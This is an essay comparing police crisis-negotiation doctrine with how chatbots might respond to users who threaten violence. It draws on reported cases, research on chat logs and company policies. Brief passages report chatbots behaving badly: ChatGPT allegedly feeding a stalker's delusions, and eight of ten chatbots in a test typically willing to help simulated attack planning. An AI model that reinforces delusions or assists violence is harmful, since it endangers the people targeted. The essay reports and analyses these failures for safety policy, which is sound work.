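# What crisis negotiation doctrine implies for AI talking with people who threaten violence

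## Who makes threats to a chatbot, and who can act on them

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to look things up and draft letters, and many also confide in them, sometimes about violence. Suppose a user types, "I'm going to hurt my brother-in-law tonight," and gives the man's name. The chatbot will reply within seconds. What should it say, and should anyone else be told about the message?

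Police forces have long experience of something similar. Crisis negotiation is the police practice of talking with a person who is threatening violence, holding hostages or barricaded somewhere, in order to end the incident without force. A neighbouring field, threat assessment, judges from behaviour and circumstances whether a person is moving towards violence, and manages the case from there. Escalation means passing a case to people with more authority or more information, the way a shop assistant fetches the manager. (It does not mean that a conversation is getting more heated.)

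A negotiator usually arrives after other officers have confirmed that the incident is real and that someone is there, whereas a chatbot has only a written message. How it should respond depends a good deal on who wrote that message.

### The people behind the sentence

Sometimes people threaten a chatbot simply because they are angry. On 24 November 2026, a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, lost patience with Claude's answers and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send the explosives as freight. Anthropic passed the message to the FBI, which passed it to the Korean police. Officers went to his home on 2 December with a tactical unit on hand, found nothing hazardous and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). 林 and 杨 (2026) reported in *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查* that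 he told the officers he had spoken in anger and had no plan to do anything.

In August another Claude user claimed to own a new AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. He too later said he was joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September, according to local reporting described in Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). Someone who had meant the threat would probably also say he was joking.

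Other people write about violence because their own thoughts scare them. A mother who keeps picturing herself harming her baby, and dreads the thought, may type "I'm going to hurt her" and mean something closer to "stop me". She may need to talk. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) cite clinical work in which patients benefited from discussing thoughts of harming others, but add that such talk needs sensitive handling and that dwelling on the fantasy may make things worse.

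A recent Florida case is hard to classify. A woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and court records list a felony charge. According to the sheriff, as reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". People write about things in diaries that they would never do, but some also write down their plans.

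Other threats come from people with delusions, who sincerely believe in an imaginary grievance. Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. One of them had come to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. This user later died by suicide during a conversation with the chatbot. Another message in the logs reads "She told me to kill them I will try. In a while." A stranger might take that for a joke. A person with delusions can endanger someone real. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking a woman, and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous.

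Other people who make threats are planning violence. The real case closest to the brother-in-law message is that of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and he soon wrote "I will kill her by the end of this month", as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He described waiting with flowers in the car park of his ex-girlfriend's gym and, if she turned him down, shooting her and then himself. OpenAI reported him, police arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

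Zhou told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). The threats were criminal either way, but even in this case nobody can say with confidence what he would have done.

Some would-be attackers make no threat. The man accused of the shooting at Florida State University messaged ChatGPT shortly before it began and asked, among other things, what time the student union was busiest, according to court documents that Quartz (2026) describes. A system that checks only for stated intent would miss that question.

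Some people who declare violent intent have no victim in mind. Novelists write murderers' monologues, and users test how a chatbot will respond. Researchers run such tests systematically. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reports that staff of CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning attacks in conversations with ten chatbots. All of their threats were false, but a convincing test has to look like a real threat.

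The same words can come from any of these people, and most of what would tell them apart (tone of voice, past behaviour, whether there is a gun in the house) is not in the words. Moore and colleagues' study gives some idea of how hard it is to distinguish them. They had a language model read each message along with the three before it and score how well it fitted the description "violent thoughts towards others". They kept only scores of nine or ten out of ten, which left 133 messages. Two researchers then read all 133 and agreed with the model on 82 (62 per cent). The same check for suicidal thoughts upheld 69 of 81. The team had to revise its instructions many times while trying to get the model to separate role-play from sincere statements.

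Those figures come from a small, self-selected group of people with delusions, and from a fast model that the team ran without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model that could see the whole conversation would very likely do better. But the human readers judged only whether a message expressed violent thoughts, so the 82 correct labels don't show whether the writer would act on those thoughts.

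### Who can act, and with what information

The model can read the text and reply to it. It cannot phone the brother-in-law, look around the room, or check that the man exists. A developer can give the model tools that let it do a little more, such as close the chat or alert a member of staff, but without them it can only reply.

The amount of text a chatbot sees varies. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that one message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, does not. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described changes meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up over time. These changes help with someone like Zhou, who wrote for two months, but not with a threat in the first message from a new account.

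A large company also runs automated detection software that scans conversations and flags some for human review. This software can scan more conversations than any staff could read, and its judgements are correspondingly crude. OpenAI concedes that automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

The reviewers are employees or contractors who read the flagged passage with the conversation around it. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the account. The company may then make a referral, which is an unsolicited report of a user to the police. OpenAI's stated threshold for a referral is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Reviewers have more context than the software and the authority to act on it, but they see only text and account details, and they cannot check on the user in person.

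Police can check a threat against evidence from outside the chat, which mattered in the Zhou case. Federal agents gave the Palm Beach County sheriff's office two months of his ChatGPT messages. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that a deputy who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Officers then checked on his ex-girlfriend, who had saved screenshots of his harassing and threatening texts. 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026) says detectives compared those texts with the chat logs and concluded that the threat was credible. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI had the texts, and Zhou had told ChatGPT that the woman did not know of the threats.

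The police file contained what Zhou wrote but none of ChatGPT's replies, so the deputy could not tell whether the chatbot had calmed Zhou, ignored him or encouraged him.

Family and clinicians may know things that the company and the police don't, such as that a man always talks this way when he drinks, or that he has stopped taking his medication. There are few ways for a chat to reach them. In July 2026 OpenAI said it would notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). For adults, the company had already announced a "trusted contact", someone the user picks in advance to be notified when the user may need support. A psychiatrist will normally hear of a threat only if the patient or a relative brings it up, and a model can only encourage that.

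On the public record, when a user threatens to attack someone tonight, the model's own reply is the only response that is sure to arrive the same evening. Anthropic told San Francisco police on a Tuesday morning about the AR-15 message, which the user had written the previous Friday afternoon. In the Korean case, eight days passed between the message and the visit, although Anthropic is said to have contacted the FBI promptly. In Zhou's case, the arrest came about six days after the sheriff's office received the records. These cases happened to reach the newspapers, and two of them involved no real emergency as far as anyone knows. Companies may move much faster when a death looks hours away, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 without any breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)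 notes, and Brinsa could find no published threshold or timetable at Anthropic.

There may also be no one monitoring the model's conversations. Many apps use another company's model through a developer interface, a paid connection that lets the app send text to the model and get text back. An audit of several providers by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that such apps get the model's baseline safety, but that AI companies tend to build their extra protections into their own consumer products. A three-person start-up selling a companion app may have no reviewers, and the company that made the model may not know who the app's users are. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on a private machine, where no company sees the conversation. The model's training is then the only safeguard, and the machine's owner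 can alter that too.

### Three decisions that debate runs together

When people argue about what a chatbot should do with the brother-in-law message, they are often arguing about different things.

One question is whether to give practical help with violence, such as advice on weapons, targets or getting away afterwards. No serious party to this debate is in favour. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, wrote that such requests should have met "an immediate and total refusal", in a passage that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reproduces. OpenAI trains its models to refuse them. Eight of the ten chatbots in the Center's test were still typically willing to assist, but no company defends that result as a policy. It is still unclear where help begins, since a question about a building's busiest hour is nearly always innocent.

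A model that declines to discuss knives still has to decide whether to keep talking. It can ask what the user's brother-in-law did, or it can end the chat.

Reporting a threat is a separate decision from ending contact, and a company can do either, both or neither. Anthropic banned the user who named Amodei and also called the police. OpenAI tells no outsider about most of its bans for violence. A company could also let the model keep talking while a reviewer calls the police, which is closer to what happens at a siege. The model decides how to reply within seconds, from the text alone, while people at the company usually decide whether to report the threat, later and with somewhat more information.

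The three are easy to confuse. OpenAI's single post about violence on 30 October 2026 covered tighter limits on information about weapons and past attacks, a plan for ChatGPT to end some conversations, and the number of police referrals.

People disagree about two decisions, one about talking and one about reporting. Either view on talking can be combined with either view on reporting, so four positions have formed.

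- **Keep talking:** the model should refuse practical help but stay in the conversation, listen and try to bring the person down from the threat, roughly as a negotiator would.
- **End the chat:** the model should refuse and stop, so that it does not become an audience for a fixation, and OpenAI has moved some way towards this by planning automatic endings for such chats and possible pauses for accounts that have several of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).
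- **Report early:** companies should alert the authorities before a threat looks imminent, a view that gained force after the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, since OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's chats for human review months beforehand, as Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, recalls.
- **Report rarely:** companies should go to the police only in clear emergencies, because people confide in chatbots without knowing who may read the conversation, and the anger that Al-Sibai recorded when OpenAI disclosed its scanning and reporting in August 2025 suggests that many users had not known.

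## How crisis negotiators work

Anyone who wants a chatbot to keep a threatening user talking is borrowing, knowingly or not, from a police practice a little over fifty years old. In September 1972, Palestinian gunmen took members of the Israeli team hostage at the Munich Olympics, and hostages died when the West German police tried to free them by force. Patrick Murphy, New York's police commissioner, thought his city might be next and ordered a plan. Louden (2019), a retired commander who worked with the city's negotiators for many years, writes that the first version stressed surrounding the scene and communicating with the hostage-takers but did not specify who should do the communicating.

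In January 1973, a robbery at a Brooklyn sporting goods shop became a 47-hour siege. All the hostages survived, but many people, some of them police, had tried to negotiate, mostly without effect. By April the city's police department had chosen a team of detectives and given them four weeks' training. Detectives were used to interviewing people, and they wore ordinary clothes.

New York police officers Harvey Schlossberg, a detective and trained psychologist, and Frank Bolz, a lieutenant, shaped the method. According to *Police crisis negotiation* (Archer and Todd, 2020), their guidelines were to contain the situation, then negotiate until it ended or they had tried everything. Containment means using a police cordon to keep the person in one place while negotiators talk. The rest of the method depends heavily on containment, because a conversation does not delay a man who can hang up and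 drive to his victim's house.

The FBI began its own research and training in 1973, and by 1999 most American police departments with at least 100 officers had adopted some version of New York's policy. New York's negotiators originally went only to confirmed hostage-takings, but later they also went to barricaded criminals and people threatening suicide. From 1984 the department required them at certain incidents where an emotionally disturbed person held no hostage. Bargaining is of limited use with someone who is in despair and wants nothing from the police, so negotiators borrowed more and more from therapy.

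### The stairway

Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano (2005), in *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation*, start from the view that most hostage-takers are driven by emotion because their usual ways of coping have failed. They see the negotiator's main task as helping such people to cope again. They present the FBI's Behavioral Change Stairway Model (the "stairway model"), which has five stages that come in order, each building on the ones before: active listening, empathy, rapport, influence and behavioural change.

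Suppose the man who was typing about his grievance against his brother-in-law is now standing in the brother-in-law's kitchen with a knife. The brother-in-law is in the corner, and police have surrounded the house. A negotiator reaches the man with the knife by phone.

She starts with active listening, a set of speaking skills that show a person they are being heard. The table lists the usual ones, with an example line for each.

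| Skill | What it is | What she might say |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | A question that he cannot answer with yes or no | "What happened between the two of you today?" |
| Paraphrase | His point, put in her words | "So you lent him the money, and when you asked for it back he laughed." |
| Emotion label | A name for the feeling she thinks she hears | "You sound humiliated." |
| Mirroring | His last few words, repeated | "Laughing at you for years?" |
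| Minimal encourager | A small sound or phrase that keeps him going | "Mm-hm. And then?" |
| Pause | Silence, left for him to fill | "That must have been hard to hear." (Then she says nothing for several seconds.) |
| "I" message | Her own reaction, stated without blame | "I get worried when you shout at him, because I can't tell what you'll do next." |
| Summary | The story so far, facts and feelings together | "He owes you money, your sister took his side, and tonight you felt you'd run out of options." |

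The negotiator also learns from the person's replies. If she says "you sound humiliated" and he snaps back that he isn't humiliated, he's broke, she has learned something useful and he is still talking. Archer and Todd point out that negotiators phrase labels in terms of how a person seems or sounds, which leaves room for correction. Poorboy and Quinby (2026), in *The aspirin of crisis negotiation*, call these skills the field's most critical component.

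In this model, empathy means that the negotiator understands how the man in the kitchen sees his situation and lets him know that she does. She can understand why he is furious about the money without accepting that he may cut anybody. Grubb (2023), in *Effective Police Negotiation*, traces this part of the method to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who thought that clients change when a therapist accepts them warmly and understands their point of view. A negotiator tries to do some of this within a few hours, while armed officers wait in the garden.

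Rapport is enough mutual trust for one person to accept influence from the other. Gary Noesner, the first chief of the FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit, said in Fresh Air's *'Stalling For Time' With An FBI Hostage Negotiator* (2010) that a negotiator has to "earn the right to be of influence". He thought this depends more on patience and sincerity than on finding the right words.

Influence usually begins with a small request. The negotiator might ask the man to lay the knife on the worktop while they talk, and only later ask him to let his brother-in-law leave the room. Grubb cites experiments in which people who had agreed to a minor request were more likely to agree to a bigger one, perhaps because they had begun to think of themselves as cooperative. In the last stage, behaviour change, the man puts the knife down and follows the negotiator's instructions as he walks out of the front door.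 She keeps them short and plain because a misunderstanding at that moment could get him shot.

Real cases rarely follow these steps in order. Archer and Todd describe negotiators moving up and down the stairs as a conversation improves or worsens, and a British version of the model treats listening as support for every stage rather than a separate step. Simon Wells, an experienced negotiator, similarly says that rapport can be lost at any point and has to be maintained throughout.

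Negotiators sometimes skip stages. CREST, a British centre for security research, describes a survey of 84 negotiators from 14 countries in which 78 per cent said they had seen a person change course before one or more of the stages had taken place. Researchers then tested early requests on volunteers who imagined being suicidal while a negotiator texted them. When the negotiator immediately asked them to move somewhere safer, 32 per cent agreed, compared with 55 per cent when the request came after the usual stages. The order seems to help, but an early request sometimes works, and in this experiment a failed one did not visibly damage the relationship. The negotiator outside the kitchen could therefore reasonably ask about the knife in her first minute.

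### What the person is talking about

The stairway gives little guidance on how to respond to what the man has just said. For that, many negotiators use S.A.F.E., a model that Mitchell Hammer and Randall Rogan began developing in the 1990s from American hostage, barricade and suicide incidents. Each of the four letters stands for something that may be a person's main concern.

Substantive demands are practical: "I want a car outside in twenty minutes." Attunement is about closeness and trust: "You're only being nice because my sister's standing next to you." Face is the man's concern for how he looks to others: "Everyone on this street thinks I'm a joke." In emotional distress, he might say, "I can't do this any more." The negotiator works out which of the four he is focused on and talks to him in those terms, because discussing practical demands does little for a man who is ashamed. Once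 things have settled a little, the negotiator tries to move him towards a safer one.

Archer and Todd analyse two American recordings that show the difference. In 2007 a police negotiator in Oceanside, California, spent two hours on the phone with a 20-year-old who had barricaded himself in his parents' house with a gun. In the last four minutes the negotiator called him a coward six times and told him six times to shut up, or words to that effect. When the young man asked for an assurance about jail, the negotiator talked over him. The young man killed himself during the call. The negotiator was adding to the shame of a man who already showed signs of it, though nobody can say whether kinder words would have saved him.

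The other recording is from Columbus, Ohio, in 2016. Jeremy Davies, a 22-year-old heroin user, had taken over a stationary police car and said he had a gun. He kept telling officers to shoot him, saying he could not go back to prison. Rich Weiner, the negotiator, began by asking why Davies thought he was going back. He said he could hear the pain in Davies's voice, described the traffic stop as "a small bump in the road", and asked him to put the gun down. Davies said "not yet". About an hour later, he agreed he could see himself getting a second chance.

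The S.A.F.E. model has critics too, including Archer. They object to treating face as one of four concerns, because a person in a siege is nearly always worried about humiliation, whatever he is talking about. The Oceanside case supports their objection, since the insults hurt the young man even though he was mainly in distress.

### Why negotiators play for time

Negotiators slow things down mainly because strong emotion interferes with thinking. In the studies that Grubb reviews, anxious people chose an option without considering each alternative and took in persuasive arguments less thoroughly. People in acute distress also tended to prioritize immediate relief over their other goals. A negotiator who opens with arguments against violence will therefore probably not persuade the person. None of those studies involved armed confrontations, though, and Grubb says that nobody has yet validated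 a model of effective negotiation against real cases.

Time also lets negotiators learn what a person needs, which may not be what he first asked for. A man who begins with "I want a car" may later say that everything is hopeless. The American Inns of Court's *Using The Skills of The NYPD Hostage Negotiators* describes this shift as common. An expert who hears it turns from discussing the car to naming the man's feelings. Meanwhile, other officers can talk to his sister, find out whether he has done this before, and study the layout of the house.

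The police lose much of this when they issue an ultimatum. Noesner found that demands and confrontation tend to make an angry man worse, and he told SBS that negotiators call this the "paradox of power": the harder they push, the more resistance they are likely to meet. A deadline also limits the police's own choices, because if officers announce that they are coming in at ten o'clock, they must either go in then, ready or not, or show that they didn't mean it.

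Negotiators take a person's deadlines seriously but usually avoid drawing his attention to them. If the man says he will cut his brother-in-law at nine, the negotiator warns her colleagues and tries to keep him talking about the money as nine approaches. If nine passes and he has hurt nobody, he has learned that he can let a threat lapse, and she has no reason to bring up the deadline.

The negotiator can still be direct. Wells recommends what negotiators call a reality check, particularly for criminals cornered by police after a failed robbery. The negotiator tells the man, roughly, that he will have to come out at some stage, and asks what is stopping him. He may say that he is afraid of prison, or that he expects the officers outside to beat him up, and she can do something about at least the second fear. Unlike an ultimatum, the question lets him decide when to come out.

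Negotiators are just as direct about intent and weapons. "Are you thinking of killing him?" is a better question than "You're not going to do anything silly, are you?", which suggests the answer. Officers planning to enter through the back door need to know if the man has a gun as well as a knife. People also reveal their intentions to others without the negotiator hearing of it. During a 1989 siege in Fort Worth, Texas, the negotiators did not know that the gunman had phoned his ex-wife and told her to destroy some things in his safe because he would not need them again.

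### Demands, promises and lies

A demand can help a negotiator because it gives them something to bargain over. Noesner describes the profession's core belief as "you never give something unless you get something in return". Early in the 1993 siege of the Branch Davidians, an armed religious sect near Waco, Texas, their leader, David Koresh, said that children would come out two by two if a radio station played his message. *Evaluation of the Handling of the Branch Davidian Stand-off in Waco, Texas* (Dennis, 1993) reports that the station played it and that children came out in pairs over the next day or so.

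Noesner was flexible about this. On 1 March, the day after the first broadcast, Koresh offered to surrender with all his followers in exchange for another. Some officials objected that the FBI would get nothing up front. Noesner argued that it would lose nothing either, and that agreeing might show the FBI to be reasonable. The FBI checked the tape for hints of a mass suicide and had it broadcast. Koresh then said God had told him to wait.

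Negotiators are wary of lying because, Noesner said, they tend to get caught, and once a person believes the negotiator has deceived him, the relationship may not recover. Noesner did lie in one case, near Sperryville, Virginia. A man was holding his former common-law wife and their small son at gunpoint upstairs in a farmhouse, and Noesner talked to him from the foot of the stairs for ten hours or more. At one point the man came so close to killing her that Noesner was waiting for the shot.

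Noesner asked what would stop him, and the woman called out, "Can you get us out of here?" The man then asked to leave in the FBI helicopter parked outside. Noesner agreed, knowing that there would be no flight and that a marksman would be waiting. The man came out with the boy strapped to his back, which left the marksman no safe shot. Agents set off loud flash grenades, the man dropped to one knee, and the marksman killed him. The woman and the boy survived. Noesner judged that he had little chance of pulling the man back from another such moment, and by then little of their relationship was left to protect.

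A negotiator can reassure someone without lying if she is careful about what she promises. Weiner told Davies that "no one said you're going back to prison", which was comforting but did not promise that he would stay out. Promises are risky partly because other people have to keep them. At Waco, two elderly women came out on 2 March and prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to murder, which the people still inside heard about on CNN. The FBI's log shows that negotiators worried about a "devastating effect", and the bureau quickly persuaded the prosecutors to drop the charges and hold the women as witnesses.

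### When the person wants nothing but the victim

Trading assumes that the person wants something the police can supply. According to Noesner, FBI figures show that only about 10 per cent of the incidents negotiators face are classic bargaining situations. In much of the rest, the person is in emotional crisis, and in some of those cases he wants to harm the person he is holding.

Three FBI agents, Dwayne Fuselier, Clinton Van Zandt and Frederick Lanceley, proposed a stricter definition of a hostage in the FBI's *Law Enforcement Bulletin* (1991). They defined a hostage as someone held and threatened in order to make a third party, usually the police, meet a substantive demand. Suppose a man is holding his brother-in-law in a kitchen. If he says, "Get me a car or I'll cut him," the brother-in-law is a hostage, and the man has a reason to keep him alive. If he says, "Go away, this is between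 me and him," that reason is absent, and the agents thought such a victim might really be an "intended homicide".

They had three American cases in mind, all from the summer of 1989. On Long Island, Jimmy Hyams shot his 18-year-old daughter in an argument about her boyfriend, then held off the police for seven hours. In Fort Worth, Manny Cabano took a woman he had lived with into a judge's chambers at gunpoint. In Stockton, California, Dang Cha Xiong broke a restraining order and threatened to shoot his wife and eight children. Hyams's daughter died of her wound, the other two men shot the women they were holding, and all three men killed themselves.

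Two of the three did make demands, but odd ones for hostage-takers. Cabano asked for two bottles of soft drink and a chance to make a statement to the media, and would not discuss releasing the woman in return. Xiong wanted the police to leave him alone with his family until his court hearing on Monday. A negotiator could have granted all of these demands without getting anyone out. Darren Zhou's messages to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend were somewhat similar, in that he was not offering to spare her in exchange for anything from the police.

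The absence of a real demand is dangerous when the person has also threatened or injured the victim, but it is not alarming by itself. The agents also describe a husband who has threatened his wife with a handgun. She has got out, but their one-year-old is still in the house, and the husband tells the police to mind their own business. He asks for nothing, but he has not threatened the child, so if there are no other warning signs the risk to the child is probably fairly low.

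Time can work against the victim in such cases. During seven hours of negotiation, Hyams assured negotiators that his daughter was alive and that he was looking after her, but she bled to death in that time.

### When talk is not enough

The same article lists what the agents called high-risk factors. Some concern the person's background:

- several pressures at once, such as debt, a broken relationship and a criminal charge
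- a background that encourages male dominance, so that surrender feels like disgrace
- earlier sieges, or earlier violence towards the same victim
- no family or friends to turn to

Others concern what he does during the incident. He seeks a confrontation with the police when he could have walked away, he threatens or hurts the victim without making a substantive demand, or he talks about suicide and puts his affairs in order. Twelve hours into his siege, Xiong called an acquaintance over to repay a $50 debt, and the agents read this as putting his affairs in order.

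They hypothesized that the more of these factors are present, the greater the risk that the person will kill the victim and then himself. However, they chose the three cases because of how they ended and did not compare them with similar sieges that ended well, though they mention one. In Kentucky in 1990, a man who had lost a custody dispute pulled a gun on his wife, his son and a social worker and threatened to kill them and himself. After about three hours of negotiation, he let them go and surrendered. The factor about male dominance has the weakest support, since it rests largely on how local officers interpreted two men's cultural backgrounds. A later study of 534 hostage and barricade incidents, *'HIGH-RISK'* (2015), found that the likelihood of violence varied greatly with the combination of factors, which a simple count would miss.

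The agents proposed three questions, which they called action criteria, for a commander deciding whether to send officers in. The answer to all three must be yes, and the factors alone are not enough to justify sending them.

The commander first asks whether an action such as an assault is necessary now. After twelve hours at a siege, people are tired and superiors are calling, so an assault that seemed a bad idea in the morning can start to look attractive. If nothing in the house has changed, the case for it is probably no better than it was.

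The action also has to be worth its risk, or "risk effective," as the agents call it. They imagine a man with an automatic weapon holding one victim in a place with a single entrance. The assault team would need 10 to 20 seconds to get in, and the negotiators believe from his history that he would open fire. Going in would endanger the victim more than waiting. An assault could be worth the risk in a different building or with a different man.

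Finally, the action must be professionally acceptable, meaning both legal and ethical. The agents' example is a father who entered a hospital room with a handgun in April 1989, disconnected his comatose baby son from life support, and cried as he held the boy until he died. Shooting the father to save the child might have been legal, but the agents thought it was much harder to say whether it would have been ethical.

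The incident commander makes this decision, not the negotiator. In the arrangement that New York formalised in 1974, detectives talk, a separate tactical unit prepares to use force, and the commander directs both, hearing each team's assessment before deciding. Because the teams work at the same time, planning an entry does not have to wait until talks have failed. The separation also lets the negotiator concentrate on the person she is talking to, since others are watching the building.

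Talk can also support the use of force, as it did at Sperryville. Wells describes how the siege at a kosher supermarket in Paris ended in January 2015. The gunman, Amedy Coulibaly, was threatening to kill his hostages if police kept trying to get in at the back. The negotiator told Coulibaly, who thought of himself as a soldier, that he had wanted to die like one and that the police were ready for him outside. Coulibaly raised the shutters, ran at the officers and was shot, and he killed no more hostages. Wells would use this approach only with extreme caution and as a last resort.

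At Waco the two sides of the operation interfered with each other. In the first half of the 51-day siege, while Noesner led the negotiators, 35 people came out. Two of them left on 12 March, and the negotiators expected more. That night the on-scene commander cut off the electricity against their advice, reasoning that cold and discomfort would drive more people out. Koresh then reported that some had changed their minds about leaving. His deputy, Steve Schneider, called the power cut a "huge, huge set-back" and said he had been thinking of coming out himself.

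The siege ended on 19 April. The FBI pumped tear gas into the building, people inside set fire to it, and Koresh and most of the followers still with him died, many from gunshot wounds. Reviewers disagreed about how much the earlier pressure had mattered. Alan Stone (1993), a Harvard psychiatrist on the review panel, faulted the coordination between the negotiators and the tactical side. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Cult Education Institute's *Negotiations to end the standoff with the Davidians*, that the FBI had moved from conciliatory talk to talk with pressure and then to pressure alone, over the objections of its own experts. Dennis accepted that applying pressure just after people had come out may have made the negotiators lose credibility. But he blamed the deaths on Koresh, who he believed was determined to stage them, and he thought protecting agents rightly took priority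 over the negotiation.

Koresh had already broken his promise to surrender before the power cut of 12 March, so it is hard to argue that patience alone would have brought everyone out. There is better evidence that the power cut delayed some departures. Before it, the people inside had said that two men, Brad Branch and Kevin Whitecliff, were about to leave, but the two did not come out until a week later.

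## The case for a model that keeps the person talking

By the time a negotiator starts talking at a siege, officers have surrounded the building, and the commander can try something else if talking fails. A man who types a threat into a chatbot may have told nobody else. If the model answers "I can't help with that" and he closes the app, he may no longer be talking to anyone about it, and he can still carry out the threat.

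People who want the model to keep talking also argue that another twenty minutes of conversation adds little danger and might remove some, because a model that won't discuss weapons, addresses or alibis gives the person making threats nothing he can use. In that time, someone who was only venting can get it out, and someone who meant the threat may mention something that a reviewer can act on, or agree to ring his brother.

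Both claims are slightly overstated. Darren Zhou told ChatGPT his plan, but he had also sent his ex-girlfriend threatening texts, so the chatbot was not the only one he had written to. And listening has little downside only if the model's sympathy doesn't feed the anger, and people disagree about whether it does.

### Rules that lean this way

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps, mainly for the models' sake. In tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called "apparent distress" with users who wanted harmful content, and in simulated conversations it tended to leave when it could. Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude has any welfare to protect, but considered the feature a precaution with little downside.

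Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat when users "might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others". Because of the word "might", Claude should keep talking with a user who threatens to kill someone even if it suspects he is bluffing. In other cases, too, ending the chat is a last resort, for when several attempts to redirect the user have failed or when the user asks Claude to end it.

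Ending a chat also doesn't cut the user off from Claude. They can start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and carry on from there. If Claude ended a chat with a man who was threatening his ex-girlfriend, he might start the next one without mentioning the threat.

Anthropic has since made more use of Claude's ability to end conversations. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in force since 12 November, addresses abusive behaviour towards its models. According to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, ending the conversation is the main way of enforcing the new rule. A man who wants help finding his ex-girlfriend may well start insulting Claude when it refuses. Ending the conversation would then fit the rule on abuse but conflict with the rule on imminent risk, which favours keeping him talking. The rule on imminent risk should surely take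 priority, because protecting a life matters more than preventing rudeness to a chatbot.

In April 2026, OpenAI said its goal for users in distress was to calm the situation and guide them to real-world support, though it was writing mostly about self-harm. But by November, Deccan Chronicle reported, it was planning to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence.

Anthropic's broader guidance is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and which it uses in training. It lists some things that Claude should do by default, whatever the business using it has instructed. One is to refer users to emergency services, or give them basic safety information, whenever there is a risk to human life. This is a minimum that falls well short of negotiation. Suppose an airline has told Claude to discuss only flights on its booking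 page. If a customer types that he is flying home to kill his wife, Claude need not discuss his marriage, but it should still tell him how to reach emergency help.

Their closest example to a threat is a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should answer, but if the user adds that he wants the knife to kill his sister, Claude should withhold the instructions and "could address the expressed intent to cause harm". Claude is therefore permitted, but not required, to talk to him about his sister. Claude may also stay wary for the rest of the chat even if he says he was joking, which is sensible given how many people say they were joking.

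Askell and Carlsmith also give a reason not to answer every angry message with a helpline number. They worry that if Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help even when it did the person no good, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Claude could then carry that lesson into other conversations.

Anthropic's more recent instructions are less compatible with negotiation. In its own apps, the company places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. In the 1 September version, published in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to keep replies short when a conversation feels risky and not to ask a user who is ready to leave to stay. The second rule is good for a chatbot that might otherwise press lonely people to keep chatting, but a negotiator would try to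 keep a man talking after he said "I'm done talking", and the rule has no exception for danger.

### What the doctrine becomes in a chat

Negotiators begin by naming the emotion they think they hear, and a model can do this too, as long as it doesn't endorse the grievance. If a man writes "she ruined my life", the model can reply "you sound furious". It shouldn't reply "anyone would be furious after what she did", because it has heard only an angry man's side of the story. Anthropic similarly tells Claude that it can validate emotions without validating false beliefs.

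This kind of listening is harder for Claude because Anthropic also instructs it to avoid claims about anyone's mental state, including the user's, and to avoid reflective listening that amplifies bad feelings. "You sound furious" is probably still allowed, since it is a guess the user can correct. Mirroring is riskier in text. When a negotiator at a siege repeats "laughing at you for years?", she invites the man to go on, and he can hear from her tone that she isn't mocking him. A user reading the same words on a screen has no tone to go by and sees his own humiliation typed back at him. A model would do better to name the feeling once and then ask a question.

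The direct question, "Are you thinking of killing her?", works almost unchanged in text, as do questions about when and about whether he has a weapon. The model should ask what he has already decided and avoid inviting him to work out the details. "Have you decided to go tonight?" is safer than "How would you do it?" The model should also avoid suggesting weapons. Anthropic tells Claude not to name specific methods when it talks with a suicidal user about safety, and a man who threatens his former partner may also be suicidal, as in Zhou's messages. The model can ask "Is there anything with you that you could hurt her with?" to find out about weapons without listing any.

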